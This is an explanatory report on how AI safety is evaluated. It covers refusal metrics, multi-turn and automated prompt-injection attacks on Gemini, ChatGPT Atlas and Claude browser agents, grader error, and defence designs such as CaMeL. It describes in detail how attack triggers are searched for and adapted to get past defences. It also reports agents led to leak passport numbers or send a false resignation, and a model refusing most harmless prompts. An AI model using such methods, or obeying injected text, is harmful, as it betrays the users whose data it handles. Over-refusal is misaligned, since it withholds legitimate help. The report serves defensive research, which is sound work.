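Failure is easy to define in the password test but not for many other harms, where a team can run a test thousands of times and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic admits at the start of *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its abilities. The test should establish whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

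Refusal rates are a poor measure of a model's safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support. Anthropic counts that as a failure, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm. It recommends that developers measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

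*RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle questions about biological research, shows that a single refusal rate can hide large differences between models. Nine models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3 percent for Grok 4.20 to 91 percent for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 would be almost useless to a researcher, and its high refusal rate on dangerous prompts is little evidence that it can tell them from harmless ones.

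Anthropic's other main criticism is of tests that use a single prompt. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a user who says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of his questions may seem harmless, but together they show that he is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and reply to the tested model's responses, so the conversation can develop differently each time. If the tested model responds inappropriately at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

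Cisco, which sells security products, compared the two kinds of test on 15 commercial models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives attack success rates for single prompts and for conversations:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
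| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 in tests with single prompts but below it in tests with conversations. Settings also affect the results. With reasoning switched on, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations fell to 43.5 percent.

Part of the gap may come from extra attempts. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 prompts each. If every prompt were an independent attempt at the single-prompt rate, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed in about 16 percent of conversations, almost exactly the 16.2 percent Cisco measured. The same calculation gives 12 percent for GPT-5.4, half the measured rate, which suggests that gradual persuasion made a real difference there. The calculation fails completely for Nova Micro, probably because the two tests used different attacks. These comparisons are rough, since Cisco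 held only about 97 conversations per model on average, which leaves a margin of error of around seven percentage points for Claude. Cisco also tested the models without the extra protections that finished products usually have. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security for *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) that such protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

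Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found a similar pattern in agents that use tools. Their automated attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adapts as it goes. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that, across 176 scenarios, some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often as in single-prompt tests.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites evidence that replacing real users with simulated ones can change an agent's measured success rate. In some studies, simulated users were too helpful, and in others they disclosed information too early. A simulated scammer who revealed his purpose in the first message would make the tested model look safer than it is.

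The password test above makes only one request, so it would miss an attack that builds up over a long session. The engineers would need a second version in which the attacker's email arrives early and the user makes several ordinary requests before the one that triggers the leak.

### When the grader is wrong

A simple program can spot most refusals, but it takes judgement to decide whether a long conversation about a widowed relative helped a scammer. Developers usually give this job to an automated grader, and its mistakes distort the result. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share of outputs that the grader marks as failures is

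observed rate = detection rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the grader catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it marks as failures.

Suppose an agent fails 2 percent of the time, and the grader catches 90 percent of failures but wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are real failures, and the grader catches 18 of them. It also flags about 29 of the 980 acceptable outputs. The measured failure rate is therefore about 4.7 percent, more than double the true rate, and over 60 percent of the flagged outputs are acceptable. Because failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

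The error also makes improvements harder to see. Even a perfect agent would appear to fail 3 percent of the time. If the engineers cut the true rate in half, to 1 percent, the observed rate would fall only from 4.7 to 3.9 percent, and they might conclude that the repair had barely worked.

If the team knows the grader's two rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true one:

*p* = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

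Here the corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 2 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the two rates are accurate. If the false-alarm rate were 4 percent, the corrected figure would be 0.9 percent, and if it were 2 percent, the figure would be 3.1 percent. To measure a 3 percent false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 acceptable outputs by hand, so human labelling may be most of the work in a trustworthy automated test.

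Recent evidence on graders' accuracy is mixed. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude judge its own conversations for signs of misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the classifier were always right and 2 percent of conversations were harmful, about four in ten flags would still be false. The classifier is also an AI system, so the reported rates measure how well it agrees with Claude, and both could miss the same harm.

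According to Kumari, Anthropic's November paper lists several known faults of AI graders. The graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models from the same developer. They may also pass a dangerous answer because it comes with a warning. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long conversations, notes that a grader's verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded and can change from one run to the next.

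A grader's accuracy also depends on what it is grading. Srivastava and colleagues describe research in which the performance of jailbreak detectors varied drastically with attack style. A detection rate measured on last year's attacks, and any correction based on it, may therefore be wrong for this year's.

*TurnFlow* limits the damage by using the language model only to extract evidence from the conversation, then applying fixed rules to reach the verdict. RAMPART's checks on tool calls go further, because they need no model to judge whether a message left the account. When the words themselves are harmful, Anthropic recommends checking the grader against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty.

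### What still needs people

Automation is best suited to repetitive testing that a red team could not do by hand, such as running the same attack 300 times, trying 100 variants of it and checking every new version of the product. It works best when the attack has a clear goal and success leaves a trace, such as a tool call. Indirect prompt injection, where RAMPART's coverage is most mature, often meets both conditions.

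Even with automated tests, a person has to decide what the agent must never do. In RAMPART, the engineer who writes the test decides this. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent drafts a list of prohibited and high-risk actions, but a person must confirm or edit it before the tests run because the rules differ between organisations. The email team would also have to decide whether a run fails when the assistant only proposes the malicious invitation and waits for the user's approval. There is a good case for counting this as a failure, given how consistently Microsoft's red team bypassed approval steps.

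Clarity deals with even earlier decisions. Microsoft writes that the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always go back to design mistakes that nobody questioned in time, such as giving an agent a tool without working through what could go wrong. Clarity prompts a team to examine the problem, the possible solutions and how they might fail. In Microsoft's example, a team wants several people to be able to edit a document at once, and Clarity prompts it to consider whether it needs this or only needs to prevent lost work. The email team might similarly find that users want replies drafted but are happy to send them themselves. It could then leave out the sending tool and would no longer have to test for the attacks that depend on it.

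For the failure analysis, several AI "thinkers" examine the design separately, from angles such as security and human factors, and the team works through the results. Clarity saves the reasoning as text files alongside the code and prompts the team to revisit them when an earlier assumption changes. Microsoft's announcement includes no measurements of how many design faults Clarity finds or misses. Its questions may still be useful, but the team has to answer them honestly and be willing to drop a feature.

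People also remain important for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. Microsoft presents RAMPART for use "alongside dedicated red teaming", where human testers supply findings and engineers encode them as tests.

A result from Anthropic suggests, though, that software can now discover new attacks, not only repeat old ones, at least where people have already defined the harm. In October 2026 the company reported that it had met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it ran from April to September to test the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers one kind of safeguard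 with a fairly clear definition of success.

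## Automated attackers against Gemini and browser agents

Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attackers against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. The attackers write indirect prompt injections, test them and improve the ones that come closest to working. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) explains how the attackers work and what they achieved against Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Google has since released newer models, so the success rates are out of date, but the methods and the mistakes they exposed are still relevant.

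The team found its first successful injections by hand. It then turned to automated attacks because Gemini's outputs varied from run to run and new versions arrived too quickly for people to keep up.

### What the attacker is trying to do

In the paper's threat model, a user asks Gemini to summarise their latest email, and Gemini calls a tool to fetch it. The email comes from an attacker, and the conversation contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini then calls another function that sends that information to the attacker. The attacker may be able to guess the user's request but can't change it, and doesn't know the private information or the earlier conversation.

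The injected text, which the paper calls a trigger, therefore has to work in conversations the attacker has never seen. Their objective is to

maximise over *x*: E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

Here *x* is the trigger, *u* is what the user has written, *d* is the private data, and *M*(*u*, *d*, *x*) is the model's output given all three. *A* is 1 if that output contains the function call the attacker wants, with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the requests and private data that real users might bring. The attacker wants the single trigger with the highest average success rate across unknown users.

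Nobody outside can calculate that average, because real conversations are private. The attacker instead invents *N* conversations and uses the average over those:

(1/*N*) × [*A*(*M*(*u*₁, *d*₁, *x*), *d*₁) + … + *A*(*M*(*u*ₙ, *d*ₙ, *x*), *d*ₙ)], where *n* = *N*

A trigger that extracts the passport number in 30 of 50 invented conversations scores 0.6. As in RAMPART, a simple program can score the runs by checking the function calls, but it counts a leak by any other route as a failed attack.

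### How the search works

The main attack methods share one loop:

1. The software writes a candidate trigger.
2. It inserts the trigger into the retrieved email or calendar entry in a random batch of 25 to 50 invented conversations.
3. It runs Gemini on the batch and scores the results.
4. It uses the scores to revise the trigger or drop it.
5. It repeats the loop, then tests the best triggers on conversations it did not use in the search.

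Changing the batch each time matters because a trigger tuned to a few conversations may fail in all the others.

The fourth step is the hardest. Most early triggers never succeed, so their success rates don't show which one to improve. Two of the methods, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, solve this by using the probability that Gemini assigns to the output the attacker wants. A revision that raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand is progress, even though both triggers would almost always fail. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes triggers and another suggests improvements based on the probability. Beam Search starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that raise the probability, so its triggers end in gibberish.

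Outside attackers usually can't see these probabilities, although researchers have found indirect ways to estimate them for some closed models. The third method, an adaptation of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only Gemini's output. It measures edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the function call the attacker wants. For example, a call to the right function with a placeholder instead of the passport number is closer than an unrelated reply. The measure is imperfect, and Shi and colleagues were unsure whether triggers that produced placeholders were worth pursuing.

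In a fourth method, Linear Generation, a language model receives some triggers that already work and adapts them to new situations. The method can produce many thousands of varied triggers, and the team used it mainly to make training data.

### Results against an undefended model

The researchers tested 12 scenarios, which combined three kinds of private data (passport numbers, US social security numbers and password-reset tokens), two formats for the retrieved text, and two tools (email and calendar). For each scenario they created 2,000 synthetic conversations, each with different private data, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They measured success on 500 test cases. The user's final request was the same throughout a scenario, so the results cover many histories and secrets but not the many ways people might phrase a request.

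In every scenario, at least one of the three search methods succeeded in more than 70 percent of test cases when Gemini 2.0 had no defences against injection. TAP came close to 100 percent in nearly all scenarios, generally after fewer than a few thousand queries. Reset tokens were harder to steal than the numbers targeted, probably because the tokens averaged 65 characters and the numbers had at most ten.

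An attacker could build a highly successful trigger for less than 10 dollars and send the same text to any number of people.

These rates don't estimate how often real attacks on Gemini users would succeed, because the team attacked the core model without the extra protections in Google's products and assumed that Gemini always retrieved the malicious text. They also reported only each method's best trigger, chosen by its score on the test set, which probably inflates the rates by a few percentage points at most. But the rates could also be too low, since each method produced fewer than 20 triggers and an attacker with more time might have found a better one.

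### Eight defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four change the text that Gemini receives, and four try to detect an attack.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | Adds a description and examples of injections before the retrieved text |
| Spotlighting | Places marker tokens throughout the retrieved text, with an instruction not to trust commands found among them |
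| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text |
| Warning | Adds an instruction after the retrieved text not to expose private information |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of random tokens |
| Self-reflection | Has Gemini judge whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to a successful attack |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has another model check whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text |
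| User-instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the response makes sense given only the user's request |

To save computing time, the researchers tested the defences in one scenario, the theft of a passport number through the calendar. They began with fixed attacks, using triggers they had developed against the undefended model. Warning worked much better than the other three defences that change the text, which helped only slightly. Much of the difference may be due to the warning's position after the attacker's text, since in-context learning also gives Gemini instructions about injections but puts them before that text.

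The detectors had middling results. The researchers set the perplexity filter to flag 1 percent of harmless text, or about one legitimate email a day for someone who receives 100. The best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The filter was unlikely to stop TAP or Actor-Critic because their triggers read like ordinary language.

For the adaptive attacks, the researchers ran the search again with each defence switched on, so the software could learn to get around it. The adaptive attack matched or beat the fixed one in 16 of the 24 pairings of eight defences with three search methods. That count alone is fairly weak evidence, because it includes ties and because 24 coin tosses would give 16 or more heads about 8 percent of the time.

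In the remaining eight pairings, the adaptive attack did worse, even though the attacker knew more. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences disrupt the search for a trigger without making the model much safer. Paraphrasing, for example, could change a trigger differently each time, so that a good revision looks bad by chance. A detector might block near misses and hopeless attempts alike, so the results don't show which to refine. A trigger developed on the undefended model avoids this problem because the search gets clear feedback there, and it may still work when the defence is on. Researchers had already seen the same effect in attacks on image classifiers. A real attacker can try both approaches, so the fairest score for a defence is the higher of the two success rates.

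*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) extends the argument to published defences against jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. According to its subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass them. Designers have to commit to a defence before attackers respond to it, so tests that use only existing attacks show how it performs before anyone has tried to beat it. The same limit applies to a regression suite built with RAMPART.

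### Training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Google used it for Gemini 2.5, in these steps:

1. The team generated a wide range of conversations with different tools, topics and private data.
2. They ran the three search methods to find strong triggers, gave these to Linear Generation to produce thousands more, and inserted the successful ones into the conversations.
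3. They ran the same conversations with the Warning defence on and kept the responses in which the attack failed. The user-instruction classifier then helped them discard any response that still tried to obey the attacker or neglected the user's request.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it learned to carry out the original request and ignore the injection. They also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need the model answers from step 3.

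The Warning defence produced examples of good behaviour that Gemini could learn to reproduce without the warning. The team included the email function in the training data but held back the calendar function to test whether the resistance would carry over to an unfamiliar tool.

They then ran new adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, without outside defences. The table gives the success rates for stealing passport numbers, with the Gemini 2.0 rate first.

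| Scenario | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 percent, which matches the percentage-point drop from an average of 89 percent to 42 percent. In relative terms, the rate fell by slightly more than half.

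The average combines very different results. Training almost eliminated the gibberish attacks but did much less against those in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably contributed to this weakness, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that robustness had not improved as much as ability.

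The success rate of TAP, the strongest attack, fell by 46 points in the email scenario but only 5 in the calendar scenario. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the training made little difference for someone whose calendar held a malicious invitation. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best trigger against Gemini 2.5 (2,160 in each scenario) than against Gemini 2.0.

Before the adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues ran a fixed test of 1,799 prompts containing triggers developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. The success rate was 92 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. They admit that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 18 percent and TAP's 94.6 percent aren't perfectly comparable, because the tools and data differed. But neither test used a tool from the training set,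 so unfamiliar tools can't explain the gap. The gap is better evidence for adaptive testing than the 16 of 24 pairings.

The team also combined the training with the Warning defence. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of adaptive TAP was 94.6 percent against the trained model alone, 10.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2 percent against the trained model with the warning. The warning accounts for most of the improvement, but it is hard to use in a real product, where people sometimes want an assistant to send their passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning and the classifiers are overfitted to the paper's simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call, and may do worse against attacks that take several steps.

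Google found no noticeable loss of usefulness in Gemini after adversarial training, though many researchers expect such training to make a model less useful. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. That is reasonable evidence of general quality, but the votes don't measure whether Gemini became too suspicious of legitimate instructions in a user's own documents.

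The training and the final test also used the same three search methods, so the results don't show how Gemini 2.5 would handle a different kind of attacker. Shi and colleagues call any protection against such an attacker "unquantifiable". They advise against relying on the model's resistance alone and recommend system-level designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component.

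Google has published less about newer models. According to VentureBeat, the model card for Gemini 3 lists prompt injection under mitigations but gives no success rate. Customers can't tell from the card whether Gemini 3 is still vulnerable to TAP.

### OpenAI's trained attacker for Atlas

The automated attackers used against Gemini search for better triggers, but the language models that write the triggers don't themselves improve. OpenAI went further for Atlas, its web browser, whose agent can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, so the attacker learned from its own successes and failures.

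While the attacker works on an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as though it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record is much more informative than a pass or fail. It might show that the agent noticed the injection but dismissed it as irrelevant to the task, which would call for a different revision than if the agent had never read it. The attacker can revise and test the draft several times before it commits to a final version. OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over criminals.

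Reinforcement learning also suits attacks whose outcome becomes clear only after many actions. The Gemini tests ended with one function call, but OpenAI reports that its attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In the company's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

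OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company used the new attacks to train another version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also studies the records for faults outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring, and can feed in techniques that real attackers use.

This is a plausible way to find faults early, but OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update. Readers can't tell how much safer the new version was, or whether it resisted a newly trained attacker or only attacks it had already seen. Gemini 2.5's fall from 92 to 18 percent on old triggers shows how misleading a test that uses only old attacks can be. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

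Some of the remaining protection depends on the user. OpenAI recommends that people keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks and check carefully before they approve an email or purchase. Microsoft's red team found approval steps easy to bypass in its own tests, so the advice to check before approving may be the least dependable of the three.

### Anthropic's browser results

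Anthropic has published more figures on browser attacks than OpenAI or Google. Its figures appear to vary erratically from one model to the next, mainly because the tests changed.

| Model | Success rate of browser attacks | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Share of attacks, with 100 attempts allowed per environment |
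| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | Share of 148 environments breached |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68%, or 0% with safeguards | Share of 148 environments breached |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% before safeguards | Share of attempts across 129 environments |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | Result across 129 scenarios |

An environment is a simulated browsing task in which the agent encounters an attack. The Opus 4.5 figures are Anthropic's own. Those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported the rate for Opus 4.8. The figure of zero for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

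The figure for Opus 4.6 counts environments, and a single success is enough to breach one, so a figure ten times that of Opus 4.5 does not mean the model is ten times as vulnerable. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of 100 environments and succeeds exactly once in 80 of them, the success rate is 80 percent per environment but 0.8 percent per attempt. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview is much more meaningful, because both figures count breached environments out of 148. The number fell from 119 (80.41 percent) to one (0.68 percent).

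No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is impressive if the attacker was strong. Anthropic's attackers adapt to the model's behavior, so this test is harder than replaying old triggers. Even so, the result is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. An attacker using a different method could do better, as TAP did against Gemini 2.5 when Beam Search failed completely.

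A test that a model passes perfectly also can't measure further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. In browser use, the score was already the best possible, so only a harder test could have shown improvement. The same card has less favourable results on related risks. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model that resists instructions hidden in text by a third party may therefore still help a user who wants to cause harm.

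Anthropic has since released more models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company choosing a browser agent should look for results on the exact version it will use.

### Why the vendors' rates can't be ranked

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 for prompt injection, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, according to VentureBeat. The newer score corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7 percent. Anthropic's rate for Opus 4.8 was about eight times as high, at 31.5 percent, but VentureBeat points out that OpenAI used known attacks on one type of product use, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. The choice of attacker could account for much of the gap, since Gemini 2.5's results differed about fivefold between old triggers and the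 best adaptive attack.

OpenAI's score is still useful for comparison with the previous model's. If the company used the same attacks on both models, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent, and customers would want to know why.

Google's 53.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 means that a single unchanged email extracted the passport number in more than half of the test conversations, whereas Anthropic's browser attacker could adapt to each environment. If the two rates were equal, Google's would be more worrying for a mass attack, because a criminal could send the same email to everyone, while Anthropic's would be more informative about a determined attacker with a particular target.

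The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 percent rate would rise to about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. The measured rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. A customer therefore can't use a published single-attempt rate to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

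Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The top-ranked vendor could therefore differ between coding and screen use.

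A fair comparison would need one tester to use the same attacker, number of tries and definition of success on every vendor's product. Gray Swan's test comes closer to this than any vendor's own figures. In it, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for which attack success rates reached 92 percent. In a later Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5. Those two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 unless Gray Swan used the same attacks in both tests.

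## CaMeL and Chrome's agent as designs that limit harm

Google's training made Gemini 2.5 harder to deceive, but the strongest adaptive attack still succeeded in more than half of the test conversations. A designer can instead follow David C's advice and limit what a deceived model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the principle behind such designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six designs limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

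In the simplest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot built this way might send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. That is too limited for an email assistant, which has to work with text from strangers. In a more flexible design, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, then keeps to the list. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the email's text.

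In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an AI agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds on this split and adds a check on the data that passes through the system.

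### Sending the notes to a changed address

Suppose a user asks a CaMeL agent to send their meeting notes to the address in a certain document. The request goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees neither the document nor the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
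3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function written by the developer) examines the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies it.

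The program might look like this:

```
document = read_file("project.txt")
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
address = quarantined_model("Find the recipient's address", document)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

An attacker who can edit the document replaces the address with their own and adds an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The instruction has no effect because the quarantined model can't call tools and no line of the program forwards the mailbox. The changed address is harder to stop because the quarantined model is supposed to return the address it finds. With Willison's split alone, the notes would go to the attacker.

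In CaMeL, the outcome depends on the policy. One policy could allow only recipients named by the user or another trusted source. It would block the attack, but it would also block the same request when the document gives the correct address, because the interpreter tracks where an address came from but doesn't check whether it is right. Another policy could allow the email if the recipient already has permission to read the notes. The intended recipient might then get the notes and the attacker wouldn't, but the attacker could still substitute a colleague who has permission but shouldn't receive this email. A policy that allows every email would leak the notes.

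The product could also show the user the address and its source, and ask for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that records like CaMeL's could make human checks more efficient, but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A user who asked for the address in the document also has little reason to suspect it.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also applies the developer's policy to every tool call.

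Control-flow integrity is a structural guarantee that holds for any text in the document, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. An attacker who deceived the quarantined model every time still couldn't add a tool call.

The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the developer labels the sources of data properly and writes a policy that forbids the harm in question. The user's request must also contain no text written by an attacker, such as text the user copied from the attacker's website, because the privileged model would read it as instructions.

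Even when all these conditions hold, an injection can put false content in a permitted action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection in a two-model agent cannot add calls but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. For example, a user who has the agent summarise three suppliers' bids for a manager might send a summary that one supplier has rigged.

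A fixed plan also gives little protection if too many of its choices depend on untrusted text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker didn't need to add any calls because they were all already in the plan. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in two runs of this task.

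Private information can also leak through an agent's decisions. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable called *rich* to true, then changes it to false only if the user's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as depending on private data. The policy then allows a later line that sends an email only if *rich* is true, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't insert these lines, because the privileged model writes the program before seeing any untrusted text, but the model could write something similar by accident.

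Garby and colleagues found another leak in the software around the interpreter, which reruns failed programs without tracking what the failures reveal. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so an attacker who repeats the attempt with different conditions could in principle extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Both leaks are much harder to exploit than a simple injection, but they show that the guarantee covers only the information the system tracks. The CaMeL paper had already called a formal treatment of the system a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of tracking gap, though their theorems still allow a single run to leak a little information by failing to finish.

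### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, travel service, bank and Slack (an office chat program), with injections that try to divert the agent. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in the CaMeL paper's own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers reply that such cases lie outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching scorer counted the quotation as a successful attack.

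Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the first version after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". He was well informed but not detached, because he had proposed the split that CaMeL builds on.

Later tests by other researchers support the security claim but also show that CaMeL fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The rival's developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so 29 may be too low. But Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but solved only 18 of 48 ordinary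 runs. Turning the policies on had halved its usefulness. They also cite a test in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's authors, describe the penalty as comparatively modest. Part of the disagreement arises because their experiments use no security policies, so they measure only the penalty of planning before reading. Without policies, an agent would send the notes to the changed address. A customer who wants protection from that attack should expect a penalty closer to the one with policies.

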